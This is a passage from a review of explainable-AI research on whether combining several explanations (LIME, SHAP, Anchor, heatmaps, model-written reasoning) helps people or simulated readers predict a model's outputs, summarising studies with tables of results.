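The mixture was interleaved, so the study doesn't show how people would use a tree and weights side by side. The results also leave out 300 people who failed the comprehension questions, nearly half of those who tried them. The 340 participants who remained are more likely to have understood both explanations, which helps to distinguish choosing one explanation from being confused.

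### What a reader can gain when two explanations disagree

Consulting a second explanation may not help even a careful reader. The tree and the weights each match the network 90% of the time. A reader who accepts their answer when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree will be right 90% of the time, however much the explanations' errors overlap. A reader who looks only at the tree is right just as often and finishes sooner. The second explanation shows which cases are doubtful, but it improves predictions only if the reader knows something about which explanation to trust in those cases.

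A third explanation can break ties when the first two disagree. If three explanations each match the network 90% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases. Independence is a strong assumption, since methods that approximate a network in similar ways will often err on the same cases.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most compared the five to ten most important features in each explanation, the order of those features, and whether each one counted for or against the output.

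Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision ranks income first, debt second and age third, with income and age counting in the applicant's favour and debt counting against. Another ranks income first, age second and debt third, with only income counting in the applicant's favour and both age and debt counting against.

| Measure | What it compares | Score in this example |
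|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Which features are in the top three | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features that count in the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | The whole order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

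They applied these measures to six attribution methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified news, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top eleven words the same position. For a network that classified defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. LIME and KernelSHAP (which splits an output among the features according to what each one adds in different combinations) agreed much more when applied to whole regions of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

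Two explanations can get a low score even when both are correct. For example, a model might output 5 × A + B for an input where A is 0 and B is 3. One common method, the gradient, measures how fast the output changes with each feature and ranks A first, by 5 to 1. Another multiplies the gradient by the feature's value and ranks B first, by 3 to 0. B produced the current output, but A will matter more if someone changes both features by the same amount. A reader who understood this could use the second explanation to account for the output and the first to predict the effect of an edit, but one who expects both to list "the important features" would see a contradiction.

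### How practitioners settle a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the network that classified defendants. Thirteen participants were academics and twelve worked in industry, and 20 of the 25 had used explanation methods before. The participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. Whenever they saw any disagreement, the researchers asked them which explanation they would rely on.

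Readers often chose between explanations for reasons that had little to do with the explanations themselves. In 33% of cases, they thought one method was inherently better, for instance because its theory was sounder or its paper more recent. In another 23%, they preferred LIME or SHAP because they thought these methods suited tabular data. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. They favoured KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7.0%.

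Choosing between two explanations by intuition is risky when the aim is to predict a model's behaviour. If the model relies on something a person would consider irrelevant, the explanation that reveals this will look wrong, and the person may discard the more useful of the two.

The survey is weaker evidence that people fail to integrate explanations, because the only possible answers were one method, the other method or "it depends". Someone who would have combined the two methods could only choose "it depends". Participants also didn't have to predict the network's output, so the results show which explanations people say they prefer, not how well they would have predicted the output with them.

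Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements between explanations in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm. Another 36% had no method and expressed uncertainty, and 14% suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. Krishna and colleagues conclude that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or had no answer. That is about 12 people, but it suggests that even specialists often lack a way to reconcile explanations.

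### Showing people explanations that conflict

Later experiments have deliberately shown people conflicting explanations, though for tasks other than predicting a model's behaviour. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people online to judge claims about COVID-19 and politics. One type of explanation covered a claim's wording and another its social context, such as who had shared it. For example, the first type might label a sentence about the pandemic having "deeply shaken our world" misleading because of its emotional language, while the second might label it true because trusted health forums had circulated it.

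In the first experiment, on COVID-19, people judged claims more accurately when they saw both explanations and the two agreed than when they saw either one alone. When the two conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Agreement also helped in the second experiment. According to Gong and colleagues, conflict led some people to fall back on what they already believed and others to examine the explanations more critically.

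The poor result for conflicting explanations doesn't prove that people were bad at combining them. If one explanation supports "true", the other supports "misleading" and both seem equally reliable, even a reader who weighs them perfectly has no more reason to predict one answer than before. To show that people fail to integrate explanations, an experimenter would have to give them a way to tell which explanation deserves more weight and find that they didn't use it.

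There is also weak evidence that people sometimes draw on both explanations. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), 15 learning-science experts considered pairs of teaching assistants, human or AI, that gave different reasons for thinking a student was struggling. The experts' trust in the AI models fell sharply when the models' reasons differed considerably, and they tolerated disagreement better between humans with exactly the same information. But when they chose which problems to act on for one student, 16 of their 31 choices came from the second assistant, and 11 of the 15 experts chose at least one from that assistant. Because the choices were so evenly divided, at least some experts probably took reasons from both.

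Designers can try to make explanations easier to reconcile by putting them in a common format. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built a display that places rules and attributions on one grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. Colour shows whether a range counts for or against an output, according to LIME or one of two versions of SHAP. The size of a square shows how many of the model's rules mention that range. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

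Three specialists evaluated the display. They found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding excessive trust in the model, but the one without a background in explanation methods had more difficulty linking the rules to the attributions. Part of the difficulty probably arose because a large square can sit on a pale cell. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that many rules may mention a range of values that affects few cases, so a high count doesn't imply a large effect. A reader who doesn't know this will see a conflict where there may be none. The evaluation had only three participants and no prediction task, so it can't show whether the common grid helps anyone predict the model's behaviour.

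Readers may also decide how much effort to put into a second explanation before they read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people using a decision aid often spent little time on even one explanation. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people received AI advice along with counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt it. When these appeared only at moments of high trust, they reduced excessive reliance on the AI by 10–23% and improved final decisions by 8–20%. They helped less when they appeared every time, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations. The researchers suggest that people stop examining counter-explanations that are always there. Readers who have settled on one explanation may ignore a second in a similar way, although people in these experiments were making decisions, not predicting the AI's behaviour.

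### Irrelevant information can weaken relevant information

Some readers may have the opposite problem and integrate material that they should ignore. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this in *The Dilution Effect* (1981). If you learn that a student studies thirty hours a week, you would probably predict high grades. Also learning that the student has brown hair and a cousin in another city shouldn't change your prediction, because neither fact has anything to do with grades. But Nisbett and colleagues found that people given such irrelevant facts tend to make less extreme predictions.

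People could produce this result by averaging evidence that they should add. If long study hours count +4 and two irrelevant facts count 0 each, the sum is 4 but the average is about 1.3. A useless second explanation could dilute the first in the same way.

CoXAM contains a similar mechanism for readers who work with weights. It measures the strength of a reader's evidence as the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of all the contributions. Two contributions of +3 and +1 give 4/4 = 1. If the reader also considers contributions of +2 and −2, the total is still 4, but the strength falls to 4/8 = 0.5. A reader whose effort and noise give them an 88% chance of answering correctly at full strength has a 73% chance at half strength, even though the two extra contributions didn't change the total.

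In a test with two possible outputs, dilution reduces accuracy less if the reader's judgment is steady. Someone whose confidence in "positive" drops from 90% to 60% still answers "positive". Accuracy falls when judgment is noisy, as in CoXAM. It also falls when people predict a number, such as the price a model will give an apartment, because a diluted estimate is too close to the middle of the range.

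Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens, and their theories have different consequences for display design. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of conversation, in which people assume that what they are told is relevant. A reader shown many explanations will likewise assume that the designer included each one for a reason. Telling readers that some explanations may not matter for a particular case might then reduce the effect.

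Peters and Rothbart propose in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that are untypical of a hard-working student weaken the prediction, while typical ones can strengthen it. By analogy, an irrelevant prototype that looks like a typical positive review might make a reader too confident that the network will output "positive", while an odd-looking one would make them hesitate. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the idea that people combine the evidence wrongly. Its experiment used simple visual stimuli and asked people how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one answer, so researchers could check the individual judgments as well as their order.

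## The view that the explanations say too little about new cases

A combination of explanations can also fail because it lacks the information needed to predict a new case. Someone predicting a network's output for an edited film review needs to know how the network responds to the edit, but the explanations all concern the original. If none of them bears on the edit, more time and a better memory won't help. This problem differs from overload and from settling on one explanation, where readers have the information but fail to use it.

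Write the edited input as *x′* and the model's output for it as *y′*. The reader also knows the original input *x* and output *y*. According to this view, a combination of four explanations fails when

average of max_y′ P(y′ | x, y, x′, e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄) = average of max_y′ P(y′ | x, y, x′)

which means that even a perfect reader predicts no better with the explanations than without them.

The condition applies to the four explanations jointly, because explanations that are useless separately can be useful together. Suppose one display shows which stored case is closest to the edited review, and another lists the network's output for every stored case without showing which is closest. A reader needs both to make a prediction. Testing each explanation separately therefore doesn't quite prove that the combination is useless. Such cases are probably rare, though, because designers usually build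 explanations to make sense on their own.

### A review that four explanations could not settle

Hase and Bansal illustrate the problem with the "bittersweet" review, which the network classified as positive. It classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". After seeing explanations, people predicted the flip in 7 of 13 responses, about what guessing would give. No method raised their accuracy on this item.

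Anchor's rule, the single word "bittersweet", no longer applied because the edit removed that word.

LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, and gave each a weight smaller than 0.04 in either direction. The baseline was 0.91, and a total above 0.5 means positive. A reader who crosses out the three changed words is left with at least 0.91 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.83, and would wrongly predict a positive output. The new words would have to lower the total by more than 0.33 to make the output negative, but LIME gave no weight for "devoid" because the original review didn't contain it.

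The decision boundary explanation, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", comes closest to being useful. It flips the output by replacing two of the same words, "bittersweet" and "rich", but it also replaces "form" and keeps "human". A reader can't tell which changes mattered, or whether the network treats "teary" more like "sappy" or "bittersweet".

The prototype was a review praising a first-time director for working around the "sappier elements" of a screenplay. The display marked no important words, so readers had to guess what the two reviews had in common. The prototype is also hard to reconcile with the decision boundary explanation, in which "sappy" is one of the changes that turn the review negative.

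A reader with all four explanations would therefore have a rule that no longer applied, a sum that suggested positive, an example that weakly suggested negative, and an unexplained resemblance. Someone who relied on the most definite of these, the LIME sum, would wrongly predict positive.

People did better on the review with the funny moment or two. Five of six responses from people with LIME or prototypes were correct, up from three of six before they saw the explanations. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words that counted most in the review's favour. LIME's total was 1.04, and removing "sucks" raises it to 1.27, so "bothers" would need a weight below −0.77 to flip the output. LIME gave "bothered" a weight of −0.44 in another review from the same materials, which suggests that the margin was wide.

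Hase and Bansal picked these two examples to illustrate success and failure, and the numbers are very small. If six people guessed at random, five or more would be right about 11% of the time. The examples are still useful because LIME pointed to "no change" in both and was right in only one. The test was balanced, so an explanation that always pointed to "no change" would be right no more often than a guess.

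### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for an output if the model gives that output whenever the condition holds. It is necessary if the model never gives the output without it. Anchor searches for conditions that are very nearly sufficient, rather than for words that are necessary.

Suppose a program makes 100 altered copies of the "bittersweet" review. Fifty keep the word, and the network classifies 48 of them as positive, so the rule holds 96% of the time. Of the 50 copies without the word, the network might classify 45 as positive, in which case the word hardly matters, or only 5, in which case it is close to necessary. Anchor could report the same rule either way, so the rule helps a reader only when an edit keeps the word.

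A necessary condition has the opposite limitation, because it lets the reader predict the network's output only when the condition fails. A decision boundary explanation supplies only part of a necessary condition. The reader can conclude that the network needed something among the replaced words, given the rest of the sentence, but not which word.

The method picks the flip with the fewest edits, and its example for the "bittersweet" review changes three words. Among the 10,000 altered copies, then, none that changed only one or two words flipped the output. The network seems to have based its positive classification on several words without needing any single one of them. None of the four explanations made this clear. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones and show which features of an example matter for a new input.

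Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this information can be missing from feature attributions that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from the reference input to the actual one. For moderately flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves.

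Suppose, for example, that two models with a single feature both output 0 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 3. If the feature rises to 4, the first model's output rises to 4 and the second model's falls to 2. With 0 as the reference, a complete method must give the feature a score of 3 in both models, so a reader can't tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall when the feature rises. A second complete method with the same reference doesn't help, because its score is also 3.

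The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. A reader who knows that the model is a straight line, for example, can still get its slope from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first, after which running the model on altered inputs can work better than a complicated attribution.

### Predicting a model that answers questions about photographs

An explanation may contain too little useful information even when it concerns the case a person has to predict. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a neural network for visual question answering (VQA), which means answering questions about photographs. They recruited 280 people online and gave each person one question, such as "What room is this?", with 50 photographs for training followed by 50 for testing.

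Some people predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000. During training, some learned after each prediction what the network had done, and some also saw one of three explanations: a chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden; attention maps over the photograph and the question; or a Grad-CAM heatmap of the regions of the photograph that support an answer.

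Feedback raised people's accuracy from 62.7% to about 76% when predicting whether the network would be right, and from 21.3% to 51.1% when predicting its exact answer. Explanations made no significant difference, whether people saw them throughout, only in training or only in the test. The 280 people were split across two tasks and many experimental conditions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanations, but that benefit would have been much smaller than the one from feedback.

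People learned from feedback that the network answered "What time is it?" with periods such as "daytime" rather than clock times, and that it was bad at counting. A heatmap for one photograph contains neither of these general facts. One participant commented that the network could look at the right spot and still answer wrongly.

However, the heatmaps contained information that people didn't extract. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a program to predict the network's failures, and it was right 73% of the time with Grad-CAM maps and 65% with ordinary image features. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they also found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

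In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) report a more favourable result for a different task. People watched a network answer questions about actions, attributes, objects and counts, then ranked these question types by how well the network handled them. For one of two networks, the final rankings correlated with the network's actual performance at 0.92 among people who had seen attention maps and 0.61 among those who had not. For the other, the difference was much smaller (0.81 and 0.76) and not significant.

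Attention maps may therefore help people judge what a network is good at. But each group had only ten people, and the difference was large partly because the control group did worse than the other network's. Ranking question types is also easier than predicting an answer, since someone can know that a network is bad at counting without knowing what number it will give.

### Where the network looks and what it sees there

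Image attributions sometimes help people predict a model's behaviour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six methods on three pairs of classes, with about 30 people in each group. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with more images. They could look back at the training images during the test, so they had to remember less.

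One network told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. Another separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tests, the network had misclassified half of the photographs that people saw. As a control, some people saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the network. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, calculated from the published scores.

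| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion (covers one region at a time) | 75% | 83% | 55% |
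| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves, and saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with leaves. Nothing helped with foxes.

Colin and colleagues propose that the maps show which part of an image the network responds to, but not what it responds to in that part. If a map is bright over snow, the viewer knows to look for snow in the next photograph. If it is bright over a fox's ear, the viewer doesn't know whether the network is responding to the ear's length, its width or how pointed it is. Both species have ears, so the viewer still doesn't know what to predict for the next photograph, and a second heatmap of the same ear wouldn't help.

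They tested this explanation against two others. The maps for foxes were not noticeably less faithful to the network, measured by how much its confidence fell when they removed the highlighted pixels. The maps were also no more complex, measured by how well the image files compressed, and this counts against a simple version of the overload view. But the highlighted regions looked more alike across the two fox species than across the classes in the other pairs.

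This fits the proposal, though three pairs of classes are too few to establish it. The researchers also used a different type of network for foxes than for huskies and wolves, which could have made its outputs harder to predict. The proposal would be more convincing if the researchers had changed only the similarity of the classes.

A method called CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tries to supply the missing information. In one example from the paper, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap shows only which parts of the photograph mattered. CRAFT also identifies two concepts, dirt and ski trousers, that the network had learned from other pictures of shovels, and marks where each appears. Someone who sees this could guess that the network might also classify a picture of a skier on muddy ground as a shovel, which would be hard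 to guess from the heatmap alone.

### Local highlights and a global word list

The hotel-review experiment that Arora and colleagues released in late 2021 gives the clearest evidence about what kind of information is missing. It had 173 participants in seven groups. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's output, then edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence, which they could watch change as they typed. The explanations highlighted influential words and appeared only in training, after the guess.

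Five groups worked with BERT, an early language model that Arora and colleagues had trained to detect fake reviews. One group saw no explanation, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from integrated gradients. For the other two groups, the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 more reviews, and it matched BERT's output 88% of the time. One of these groups saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and the other saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 words that counted most toward each class. The table gives the share of outputs that people guessed correctly over the whole session, and the results of their edits in the test.

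| Explanation of BERT in training | Outputs guessed correctly | Average fall in confidence | Outputs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and the word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

When editing new reviews in the test, only the group with the word list did significantly better than the group without explanations. LIME and integrated gradients didn't help, even though people used them. When people with LIME first replaced a word in a training review, they chose one from the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time.

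A local explanation can highlight only words in the current review, while a global list also covers words that might appear in the next review or that an editor might add. In the test, people who had seen the list still included a listed word in about 18% of their insertions when it was no longer on the screen. A similar list for the film-review network might have given a reader some idea of how the network treats "devoid", which no explanation of the original "bittersweet" review could do directly.

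The last group saw both the highlights and the list, and it did better than the group that saw only the highlights. The gap in confidence was about nine points, or roughly three standard errors as calculated from the published intervals. The list therefore supplied something that the highlights lacked. But no group saw the list alone, so the highlights may have contributed nothing.

None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the classifier's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations and use them in an edit without understanding how all the words in a review combine. Two other groups worked with a linear classifier, and seeing its exact weights barely improved their guesses (54.5% correct, against 53.1% without the weights). They had seen weights only for words in the training reviews, so they may not have known the weights of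 new words, but they may also have been unable to add up the weights they did know.

### Explanations that language models write themselves

Language models can explain their answers in prose, which could in principle cover far more than a heatmap. Hong and Roth's before-and-after experiment, released in January 2026, tested whether such explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted its answers to edited yes/no questions, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was either reasoning that GPT-4 had written before answering or a justification it had written afterwards, never both.

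There were 50 original questions, each with seven edited versions. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four followed fixed recipes.

| Edited question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption behind the question | 36% | 40% |
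| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 predictions of each type, this is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test, and a rough calculation suggests that the gain would be statistically significant only if people had changed fewer than about 60 of their answers. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice could explain some of the gain. Meanwhile, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

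People did worst when the edit changed an assumption. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. It explained that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, that they are meant as awards, and that the game would damage them. In the edited question, the Oscars had been modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the first objection and leaves the others. The explanation doesn't indicate which of these reasons GPT-4 would need to answer no again, so a reader faces the same difficulty as with the "bittersweet" review.

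Participants noticed such gaps. One wrote that the explanation relied on all the conditions being met, but the new question had changed one, so it was unclear what GPT-4 would say. Participants did better when the explanation stated a general criterion that they could apply to the new question. When the new question was almost the same as the old one, they usually guessed correctly without any explanation.

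A second explanation could help people predict GPT-4's answer about the Oscars if it showed which reasons mattered, for instance by reporting GPT-4's answer when only the weight changed, but not if it just listed the same objections again.

### Components that helped when shown alone

A lack of information about new cases can't explain every failed combination, because some explanations have helped people when shown alone. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME significantly improved predictions on income records, but the Composite, which included the same LIME explanations, barely improved them. If LIME's benefit was real, the Composite also contained useful information, and the problem must be how it was displayed or how people read it. But the evidence that LIME did better than the Composite is weak, so there may be no difference to explain.

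Prototypes helped with counterfactual questions, but they are a weaker counterexample because Hase and Bansal changed them for the Composite, which may have removed the useful content.

LIME may have helped with income records but not film reviews because every record has the same attributes. A weight for education in one record is a reasonable guide to the next, but a weight for "bittersweet" is useless for most other reviews because they don't contain the word. If so, the explanations' lack of information about new cases more plausibly accounts for the Composite's weak results on reviews than for its results on income records.

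An experimenter can narrow down the cause by testing each explanation alone, in the same form as in the combination. If one clearly helps but the combination doesn't, a simpler display or more practice might recover the benefit. If none helps, simplifying the display is unlikely to be enough, and readers probably need a different kind of information, such as general rules or the model's outputs on similar cases.

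## Whether simulated readers can show where the information is lost

If people predict a model no better with four explanations than with one, the problem may be the explanations or how people read them. A simulated reader, which is a program that receives the same explanations as a person and predicts the same outputs, can help show which. If it predicts better with all four explanations than with the best one, the combination contains useful information that people are missing.

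An ideal reader can't expect to lose accuracy by receiving more information, but a program that simulates a reader only approximates this ideal. Its score is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy possible with the explanations, and a better program might score higher.

### Four possible outcomes

In this table, "gain" means predicting better with the combination than with the best single explanation.

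| | People gain | People don't gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Program gains** | The combination contains information that people can use, though people and the program may use different parts of it. | The information is there, but people don't extract it. The cause could be overload, relying on one explanation, or a pattern too subtle for a person to notice. |
| **Program doesn't gain** | People found something the program missed, or they benefited from something else, such as longer study. | The combination may add nothing. The program may also be too weak to use it, or may predict well enough without it. |

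The top-right outcome shows that the explanations contain the needed information, but not what went wrong when people read them. To investigate, an experimenter could give the program human limitations, such as a faulty memory, and check which ones reproduce people's mistakes. CoXAM, which simulates a person reasoning with rules and weights, works this way.

How much an explanation helps a program also depends on how much the program has been trained. Suppose a model outputs "yes" whenever two attributes add up to more than 10. A program trained on 16 examples may not discover this rule, so an explanation that shows the sum will help it a lot. After 100,000 examples, the program will probably have learned the rule, so the same explanation won't help.

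### Training programs on what participants would see

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed using simulated readers to choose explanations before running a study with people. They first build a dataset in which each item pairs what a participant would see, such as an income record and its LIME weights, with the correct answer to the participant's question. They then train a program, which they call an agent, to predict the answer, and test it on new items. They train a separate agent for each explanation method and treat the methods with the most accurate agents as the most promising.

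They tried this on three questions. The first was forward simulation with income records, using human results from Hase and Bansal. The second was whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. Each item came from a different model, so an agent couldn't memorise how one model behaved. The third was whether a model's training data contained a particular error, which is a question about the data and not about the model's next output. For the second and third questions, they recruited 20 people online for each condition. Each person practised on 15 items with feedback and then answered 15 more.

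The table gives the agents' accuracy in the setting with the most data, next to people's accuracy. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values.

| Question | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
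| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did the data contain the error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

On all three questions, agents and people did best with the same explanations, but the agents' accuracy was a poor guide to people's accuracy, and small differences between agents did not reliably carry over to people. On the second question, SHAP raised the agent's accuracy by 4.6 points, while people scored 7.2 points lower with SHAP than without it, though that drop was not significant. Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to forecast people's, or relying on small gaps between agents.

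SHAP's results on the second question are a good example of missing content, since neither people nor the agent benefited much from it. There is also an independent reason to expect this result, because a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, which is the gap Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem describes. With LIME, the agent gained 39 points and people gained 21. Many participants learned to use LIME but others did not, so some of the information was lost when people read the explanations.

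The agreement on forward simulation is weaker evidence. The human figures combine forward and counterfactual questions, and for both types people predicted an output without seeing an explanation of it. The agents did see that explanation, so with LIME they could approach 100% accuracy by learning to add up the weights.

Chen and colleagues left out the Composite, prototypes and decision boundaries because none of these had outperformed the standard methods with people. That makes sense when the aim is to find promising explanations, but it removed the comparison that matters most here, between an agent with all four explanations and an agent with only LIME. This comparison would have to use the counterfactual test, in which the explanation concerns the original input, because an agent that already scores 100% with LIME has no room to improve.

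### Two predictors, one with explanations

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, made a similar test one of four standard checks on an explanation method. They train two agents to imitate the same model. One receives each input with its explanation and the other receives only the input. The explanation's score is

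accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

The experiments use F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, instead of accuracy. The resulting score is called simulatability, although no person makes a prediction.

The models were versions of BERT and BART, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, and each agent had the same architecture as the model it imitated. The models classified whether one text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. For "A man is sleeping on a bench" and "A man is running", single-word highlights might mark "sleeping" and "running" separately, while a word-pair highlight would link them. Sun and colleagues gave every agent the same number of distinct words so that no method had the advantage of showing more text. Highlighting pairs of phrases helped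 the agents most.

These agents also saw explanations of the outputs they had to predict, and those explanations can reveal the outputs. Sun and colleagues argue that nothing leaks because the explanations contain only words from the input, but the methods use the model's calculations to choose those words. For example, a link between "sleeping" and "running" strongly suggests that the model answered "contradiction".

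Each explanation method had a separate agent, so the framework compares methods but doesn't test combinations of them. It could easily be extended to do so by comparing an agent that received both single words and pairs of phrases with the agent that received only the pairs. The difference would estimate what the single words add.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the framework, Sun (2026) argues that highlights, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning give complementary perspectives on a model. The thesis summary lists ways of evaluating these forms, two techniques for generating written explanations, and a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a fact-checking model's verdicts. As summarised, none of this work tests whether several forms together improve predictions of a model's output.

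### A language model as the reader

A language model can read a written explanation without special training, which makes it a convenient substitute for a person. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer a new question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini made predictions both with and without an explanation of the smaller model's answer to an earlier question. The test used 1,204 pairs of earlier and new questions.

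Some explanations named the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, according to a method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect. The model wrote others itself, either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
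|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |

The third row tests a combination directly, and the sentence and word together did worse than the sentence alone. For Llama, the sentence led to a net 204 more correct predictions than no explanation, while the two together led to 107. With 1,204 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2 points if the two sets of predictions are independent. The losses of 8.1 points for Llama and 5.9 for Qwen are therefore too large to be due to chance, but Mistral's loss of 1.8 points could be.

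An ideal reader couldn't do worse with the combination than with the sentence alone, because the combination contains that sentence. GPT-5-mini can easily hold one more word in its input, so a shortage of memory is an unlikely cause. The extra word may have pulled its predictions toward the answer to the original question. A program can fail to use information in its input, so its failure to gain from a combination is not good evidence that the combination adds nothing useful.

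More of the same kind of explanation helped. Averaged over the three models, the gain rose from 13.8 points with one sentence to 16.9 with three. When the explanation also included influential words, the gain fell from 8.6 points with one item to 8.1 with three.

The models' own reasoning helped most, but much of its value depended little on which model produced it. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average. Those models' own reasoning raised it by 20.3 points, so Llama's was about 90% as useful. In one example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but according to the reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Knowing this helps predict any model that reads the passage carefully.

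### Explanations that help weak readers and mislead strong ones

The same explanation can help one program and harm another. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models and tested which prompt changes affected them. For example, Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

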